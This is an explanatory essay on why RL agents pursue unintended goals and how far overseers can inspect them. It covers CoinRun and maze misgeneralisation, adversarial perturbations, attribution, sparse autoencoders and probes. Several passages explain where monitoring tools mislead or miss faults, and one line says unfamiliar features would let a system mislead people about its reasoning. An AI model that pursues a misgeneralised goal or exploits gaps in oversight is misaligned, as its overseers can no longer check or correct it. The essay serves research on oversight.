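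The channel only partly explains the agents' choices. An agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. In another test, 100 agents learned to reach a pure red line, which appears in only one channel. When offered a yellow line or a red gem, they split about evenly again, and the researchers could not explain why. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

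In a study with a larger set of objects, by contrast, shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did, and a cross had the strongest effect. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional agents to reach objects with one of four shapes and one of three colours. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, some with new shapes or colours, and ran 100 trials per pair.

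These preferences were also orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, even though training never included a choice between two rewarded objects. So an agent with an unintended goal can still behave consistently.

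Most of the agents had trained on two goals in succession, and what they learned first persisted. If an agent first learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring, redness already predicts the reward in the second stage, so the agent learns to value rings less than it otherwise would. Reversing the two stages can change the agent's final preferences considerably. The weights at the start of training also determined which cue training favored in the four-pixel example, but here the earlier task had set those weights.

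The studies differ on whether convolutional agents favour colour or shape, so convolution alone evidently doesn't determine the preference. The studies used different mazes, objects and image sizes, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

### How much training data it takes

A designer can often prevent goal misgeneralisation by including training levels that separate the intended goal from the misleading one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible result in any level is at most 1, an agent that always pursues the misleading goal loses at most 1 in each level that separates the goals and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, the share of training levels that separate the goals.

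In practice, training stops before the agent is optimal. If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then it would accept an agent with the wrong goal. For example, with 1% separating levels and a tolerance of 2%, training might never correct the mistake. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't account for the learner's inductive bias.

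Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained convolutional agents in three mazes, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. Seven times as much training in the third maze helped only slightly.

They also tested methods that concentrate training on levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible result. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the levels that reveal its mistake, so training keeps returning to them. In theory this solves the problem, because an agent that acts perfectly has no regret in any level. If training finds an agent whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture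 of levels, including the one in deployment.

In practice, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% separating levels in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner. Standard training needed about 10% in that maze and one other. The most advanced regret-based method succeeded in all three mazes even at 0.001%, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in one maze. All these methods need a correct reward in the separating levels and some way to find or generate such levels.

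The third maze, where cheese sits on a dish but the two are separated at test time, provides another check on the two-cue proof. The agent receives its surroundings as a stack of grids. The main experiments marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six, but otherwise treated the two symmetrically. When the researchers marked the dish in only one grid, even standard training was fairly robust with very few levels that separated the cheese from the dish. The bias towards the dish had nothing to do with how cheese and dishes look to people. Each extra grid for the dish gives gradient descent another set of weights through which the dish can influence the output, much as doubling the brightness did for the distant pixels.

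### When the simpler rule wins

The preference for simple rules can also work against the designer. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe it using a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy wins eventually, but a simpler and less accurate solution can win for a long time.

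Suppose a few training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end, so that "go right" has an average loss 0.01 higher than "go to the coin", but its complexity is lower by 5 (these figures are invented). After 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to the total for "go right" and the lower complexity subtracts about 35, so "go right" has the lower total. After 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, so "go to the coin" has the lower total. If the coin is always at the end, both rules have the same loss, and "go right" keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

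Networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the parallel between the two as a hypothesis. Their measure of complexity also depends on the network and the data, so a rule that is simple for one architecture may not be simple for another. Convolution may well change which rules are simple, but a simple rule is not always the intended one.

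### Changes too small for people to see

Adversarial perturbations can also expose differences between the patterns a network uses and those people use. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested them on convolutional agents for four Atari games, including Pong. The input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

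For a network that just computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, the most damaging way to change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ is to move each one in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The output then changes by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the total for 28,224 pixels is 0.28, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Deep networks often behave roughly linearly over small changes, so the attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. In many of Huang and colleagues' tests, changes of 0.001, which are too small for an ordinary image file to record, cut the agent's score by at least half.

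A different attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. In one Pong frame, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball, a mistake most people could understand.

Perturbations designed for one agent often worked on another with different starting weights or a different training algorithm, though less well. Ilyas and colleagues explain such transfer by arguing that separately trained networks learn the same predictive but fragile patterns. To test this, they made tiny changes to photographs so that a standard network would misclassify them, for instance a dog as a cat, and then gave each photograph that wrong label. To a person, the labels looked like mistakes. Yet a new network trained on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so it must have learned patterns that distinguish cats from dogs but that people don't notice.

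This is good evidence for the first premise, but it does not cover every adversarial perturbation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish perturbations that use predictive patterns from those that exploit a blind spot of one trained network. They compared ordinary adversarial pictures with others designed not to fool copies of the network trained from different random seeds. After small random rotations, crops and changes of colour, the ordinary pictures still made the network give the attacker's label 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the others. Many of the successful attacks with very small perturbations exploited blind spots, while most of those with larger perturbations used predictive patterns.

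*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile patterns are entangled with robust ones, and that people may be able to understand them better than the perturbations suggest.

All these attacks succeeded against convolutional networks, which are sensitive to pixel layout, so indifference to layout does not by itself explain this vulnerability. Fully connected agents trained on scrambled frames are on average exactly as vulnerable to attacks of a given size as those trained on ordinary frames. This follows from the equivariance proof, because reordering the pixels of a perturbation changes neither its largest value nor its total size.

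In the recent experiments, training has a clearer effect than architecture. The networks with frozen spatial filters were no longer more robust than the others once the researchers trained all the networks to resist attacks. Crawford and colleagues found that this kind of training, which adds adversarial pictures to the training data, protected well against blind-spot attacks. With this training, most perturbations could exploit predictive patterns only when they reached about an eighth of the full brightness range. Another method, which favors weights that can change slightly without raising the error much, protected mainly against blind-spot attacks. These experiments used networks that label small photographs, so the figures may not apply to agents or to large pretrained models.

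### Texture and outline

Convolutional networks trained on photographs often rely on texture, such as fur or feathers, while people rely more on outlines. This may help explain why ResNet50 handled small shuffled blocks so much better than people did, since the shuffling destroys most outlines but keeps patches of texture.

Locality probably contributes to this preference for texture. A small window can detect a patch of fur in an early layer, but the network has to combine many windows to detect an outline. A fully connected network has no such reason to favour texture. The assumption of locality suits photographs and usually improves accuracy, but it can also lead a network to recognise animals by features that people would consider secondary.

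Brown and Young found that their agents favoured shape over colour, and they cite studies that found the same in convolutional image classifiers. This is consistent with the preference for texture, because their objects had plain colours and almost no texture. A network's preferences depend on the cues in its training pictures as well as on its architecture.

### Would human-like preferences be safer?

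The argument depends on the assumption that an agent with more human-like preferences would choose the intended pattern more often. In CoinRun this seems right, because most people know that coins in games are for collecting. But a designer might want the agent to reach the end of the level and put a coin there only as decoration. The levels, rewards and training could be identical. An agent that ran past a misplaced coin would then be doing what its designer wanted, and one with a human-like interest in coins would fail.

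No preference can be right for both designers, because they mean different things by the same data. Human-like preferences should be right more often, since designers are people and tend to build games that other people can understand. These preferences are least reliable when appearances mislead, as when players mistook spikes for ice cream or pretrained models mistook abstract games for Tetris or Breakout.

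Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasize data instead. They argue that most current methods for making AI systems do what people want work by shaping the training data, and that researchers need to understand how data determines what a model learns internally. The maze and CoinRun experiments give this view some support, because agents with the same kind of network pursued the right or wrong goal depending on a small share of their training levels.

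Changing the data works best when the designer knows which patterns to separate. A designer who has noticed that the coin is always at the end can move it, but a complex task may contain many such coincidences that nobody has noticed. What the agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, including any that comes from its architecture or pretraining.

The experiments on goal misgeneralisation also varied the data far more than the architecture, so they don't show how much architecture matters. A direct test would train fully connected, convolutional and pretrained agents on the same CoinRun levels until they scored equally well, and then move the coin. Half of the fully connected agents could be trained on scrambled frames. The equivariance proof implies that these would miss the coin as often as the other fully connected agents, but it doesn't show whether convolutional agents would miss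 it less often.

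## What a human overseer can see and check

If nobody noticed a misleading pattern in the training levels, someone may still catch it by inspecting the trained agent. An overseer can look at the agent's inputs, its internal features (the patterns its hidden units respond to) and its behaviour. An overseer who knows how the frames were scrambled can inspect an agent trained on them in all three ways, just as well as one trained on normal frames.

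### When the overseer knows the scramble

The equivariance proof describes two matched Pong agents, one trained on frames $x$ and the other on scrambled frames $Px$. The overseer can read the second agent's inputs by unscrambling them with $P^\top$. The agents' hidden units match, so if the 17th unit of one responds to a ball near the top of the screen, the 17th unit of the other does too. Both agents also make the same moves, which the overseer can watch on an ordinary screen.

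If $f$ is the ordinary agent's output and $f_s$ the scrambled agent's, then

$$f_s(Px) = f(x), \qquad \nabla f_s(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x).$$

The two agents are the same function in different coordinates. The second equation covers tools that use gradients to mark the important pixels. The marks come out in scrambled order, and $P^\top$ puts them back. (Agents trained separately won't match unit for unit, but neither will two agents trained on ordinary frames.)

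An overseer who doesn't know how the pixels were scrambled can't read the inputs until someone recovers the layout from the correlations between pixels. Even before that, the overseer can watch the game and note what is happening whenever a particular unit is active. Inputs that never had a human-readable form, such as the tokens that a vision transformer passes to a language model, are a harder case because there is no original picture to restore.

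Readable inputs are useful because some faults arise before the input reaches the network. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained agents like Karpathy's on their own version of Pong. A slow ball sometimes covered the same pixels in two successive frames, so subtracting one frame from the other erased it. Keeping only every second pixel also made the ball flicker. Anyone looking at the difference images could see that the ball was missing, but could tell from the score only that the agent played badly.

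### Karpathy's pictures of the weights

Karpathy laid out each hidden unit's 6,400 first-layer weights as an 80 by 80 picture, with positive weights in white and negative ones in black, and published 40 of the 200 pictures. Several show the ball's paths as lines striped in black and white.

The stripes come from the difference image, in which the ball is 1 at its new position and −1 at its old one. Suppose the weights along a line alternate between 1 (white) and −1 (black), and the ball moves one stripe per frame. When it moves from a black stripe to a white one, the unit's sum is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. On the next frame it moves from white to black and the sum is −2, which the unit turns into 0. So the unit switches on and off as the ball travels, as Karpathy describes. A ball going the other way would produce the same sums, so the output of a unit with perfectly regular stripes would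 not show which way the ball was moving.

The matching scrambled agent has the same weights in a different order, so they look like noise when drawn as an 80 by 80 picture. Putting the weights back in screen order would restore the stripes, but an overseer who saw only the noisy picture might conclude that the agent had learned nothing intelligible.

These pictures cover only the first layer, and they don't show whether the agent's moves depend on the ball or on the opponent's paddle. Neuwirth and Riley built a live display of their network that lights up active units and their connections in red. Their 200-unit agent often beat an opponent that always followed the ball. Against a person, or an opponent that moved at random while the ball was travelling away, it did no better than random play. This result, not the display, led Neuwirth and Riley to suspect that the agent had been using the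 opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. If so, a fully connected agent can develop the same fault as the convolutional ones.

### Attribution and feature visualisation

Units in deeper layers take their input from other units, so their weights can't be drawn directly as pictures of the screen. Attribution estimates how much each input or hidden unit contributed to a particular output. Feature visualisation searches for the pattern a unit responds to.

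A simple form of attribution multiplies each unit's activation (the number it passes on) by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$ and the activation $a$ is 2. The gradient there is 0, so the attribution is 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without the activation. Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values:

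$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example the average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be. With many units, the attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

Feature visualisation finds images that strongly activate a unit, either by adjusting random noise or by searching recorded frames. The strongest examples can mislead. A unit that responds mainly to platforms and slightly to saws will peak where both are present, so every example may contain a saw.

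In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied these methods to the critic of a convolutional agent trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's output is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level. They traced this estimate back to the third of five convolutional layers, combined that layer's 32 channels into a few features, and found the frames that activated each feature most. Many features were easy to name, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Their display coloured each feature on the frame and showed whether it raised or lowered the estimate.

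The agent failed about one in 200 levels, and the display usually helped explain why. In one case a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped too far and hit it. The display also showed mistakes that did not affect play. The critic's estimate once rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

To test their interpretation of the buzzsaw feature, the researchers edited the next layer's weights to ignore it. The agent then failed 12.76% of 10,000 levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures barely changed. This is strong evidence that the feature detected buzzsaws, as its label suggested. But when the researchers left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. It therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display did not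 show.

Generating images from noise failed beyond the first layer, producing only clouds of colour. Changing the method, the game's graphics and the training did not help. Hilton and colleagues think the agent recognised objects from a few telltale pixels. Such shortcuts work on frames from the game but behave unpredictably on the arbitrary images that the method generates.

### Readable features and varied training levels

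The features that Hilton and colleagues could name corresponded to objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from one game level to the next. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary little, the network can memorise them without learning features that work on other data.

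They tested this by training agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight main features made sense.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable, average | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
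| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training scores did not reveal these differences. The ratings were subjective, as the ranges show. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, the choice of training levels also matters for later studies. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies attribution methods to five CoinRun agents, one of them transformer-based, but each agent trained on only ten levels.

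An overseer also can't tell what an agent is pursuing from readable features alone. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimate should rise by two points there, the network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both give the same total in training, so an overseer could find a clear coin detector in an agent that would still run past a coin placed elsewhere.

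### How far the tools depend on layout

Integrated gradients would work on Karpathy's agent, since they require only a network with gradients. Other parts of Hilton and colleagues' method rely on convolution. The researchers found features by pooling activations from every position in the frame, which makes sense because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at each position. Their display could put a coloured mark on a coin because each position in the hidden layer corresponds to a place in the picture.

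A unit in a fully connected layer has no position in the frame, so to see what it responds to, an overseer would have to trace its activity back to individual pixels or collect whole frames that activate it. A channel in a convolutional layer can still respond to more than one thing. The feature that detected coins also responded to a marker in the top left corner that showed the agent's speed.

Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which make fewer assumptions about layout. These are small networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. They address the problem that one unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses one on vision-language-action policies, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. For activations $h$, it computes

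$$z = \max\bigl(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(z) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the 64 largest of 2,048 features and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 500 recorded runs to see whether the activations and features carry information about success and failure.

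These equations don't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The matched ordinary and scrambled Pong agents have the same hidden activations, so the same autoencoder would work for both. Layout is still useful for seeing where in a picture a feature is active. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this possible by training autoencoders on the activations for individual patches of a vision transformer. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in vision transformers, models that combine images with text, and image generators.

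Naming a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can look alike even when the feature has no effect on the model's output, and recommends changing the feature to see whether the output changes. For robot policies, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against expecting cleanly separated features, because a policy may not organise what it has learned into distinct concepts.

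### Would a capable learner share our concepts?

Some features may match no human concept, which would make them unreadable however good the tools are. Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, considered the more hopeful possibility that there is one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, which might lead people and machines to similar concepts by different routes. In a paper announced by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, he also reviewed evidence that the brain forms concepts from a fairly small set of rules that designers might be able to imitate.

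A commenter, jacob_cannell, went further, arguing that given the data, the goal and the available computation, there is only one optimal solution, apart from equivalent encodings, and that learners converge as they approach it. One piece of evidence is that the brain's early visual areas and networks trained on natural images develop similar edge filters. Sotala replied that this also assumes that the same organisation is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that the brain is close to optimal. He thought the brain might be close in combining sight and touch, but probably not in abstract mathematics.

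The claim of a single optimum is too strong even for Pong. If a paddle always matches the ball's height, following the paddle works as well as following the ball, so better optimisation won't favour either. The exception for equivalent encodings also matters a great deal to an overseer, because networks that give identical answers can store different quantities. One network might store the ball's height $b$ and the paddle's height $p$ in separate units, while another stores $b + p$ and $b - p$ and so has no unit for the ball alone.

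Another commenter, orthonormal, was more worried about situations unlike anything in training, such as those created by future technology. A learned concept can match ours on every known example and still leave many ways to extend it to new ones. Aeroplanes raised this problem for land ownership, because a boundary on a map doesn't show how high the owner's rights extend. Sotala suggested that an AI could judge new cases by its existing values, much as people do. orthonormal doubted that an AI's best guess would be good enough, because a very capable AI would face so many new possibilities at once.

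The answer may depend on the kind of concept. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects advanced systems to keep roughly human concepts for things we perceive, such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It expects much less agreement in theoretical science, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. It also doesn't expect agreement on concepts invented for a special purpose, since nobody would see a piece of wood as a pawn without the game of chess.

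The CoinRun features fit the part about perception only loosely. The detectors for coins and buzzsaws were readable, but the simplest features seemed to be memorised combinations of colours, and the most abstract ones were mixtures that the researchers could not decipher. Ilyas and colleagues' networks are stronger evidence against that part, because they told cats from dogs by patterns that people don't notice.

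A system that uses unfamiliar features can still be reliable. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes this point about image classifiers, which can work well enough despite making some mistakes that no person would. But unfamiliar features make it harder for an overseer to predict where the system will fail. The essay on alien concepts adds that they would make it easier for a system to mislead people about its reasoning.

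### Checks that don't require readable features

Watching an agent play normally can give the wrong idea of its strategy. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But saliency maps, which mark the parts of a frame that most affect the agent's output, suggested that as the ball approached, the output depended on little except the agent's own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was probably exploiting the game's predictability.

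Saliency maps can also mislead. They had looked sensible for the agents that failed when the opponent's paddle became invisible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite Atrey and colleagues, who concluded in 2019 that saliency maps are not enough to explain behaviour and that researchers should also change the situation and see what the agent does.

These tests don't require access to the network, but someone has to think of the right change. The result can also be ambiguous. An agent that fails when the paddle disappears may have been relying on it, or the unfamiliar picture may have disrupted its other features. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball. That version would be less informative for an agent like Karpathy's, because a motionless paddle vanishes from the difference image.

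An overseer can easily miss rare failures. If an agent fails one level in 200, as Hilton and colleagues' did, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 random levels is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. It takes about 600 levels to reduce that chance to 5%. Testing on ordinary levels will never reveal a fault that appears only when the coin has moved.

A probe looks inside the network without requiring anyone to interpret its units. The overseer records the hidden activations $h$ along with some known quantity $q$, such as the ball's height, and finds the weights $u$ and constant $c$ that minimise

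$$\sum_i (u \cdot h_i + c - q_i)^2.$$

If the formula also predicts $q$ well on new frames, the activations contain information about $q$. This test works even if no single unit stands for the ball, as in the network that stores $b + p$ and $b - p$.

However, a probe may succeed only because the quantity it predicts is correlated with something else the agent represents. Suppose the agent represents the opponent's paddle and nothing else, and the paddle's height has a correlation of 0.95 with the ball's. A probe for the ball's height would account for 0.95², or about 90%, of its variation. Testing the probe on games where the opponent moves at random would expose the mistake. Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To find out, the overseer has to change the activations and see whether the agent's moves change. If the probe predicts poorly, that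 is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the quantity in a way that a weighted sum can't recover.

Probes also find only what someone thought to measure. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* instead starts from behaviour. It identifies events in recorded robot runs, then scores each feature by how well it matches them. This can pick out features that nobody had named, but only if they are connected with one of those events.

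Designers can avoid some of this work by building agents like Delfosse and colleagues', which choose moves from named quantities such as the positions of objects. The researchers first train a small network, then convert it into a decision tree, a series of explicit tests that a person can follow. On nine Atari games, their agents scored about as well as ordinary deep agents, or better. In these experiments, though, a program extracted the objects' positions from the game. If a learned detector supplied them instead and mistook a paddle for the ball, the tree would show a sensible rule applied to the wrong object.
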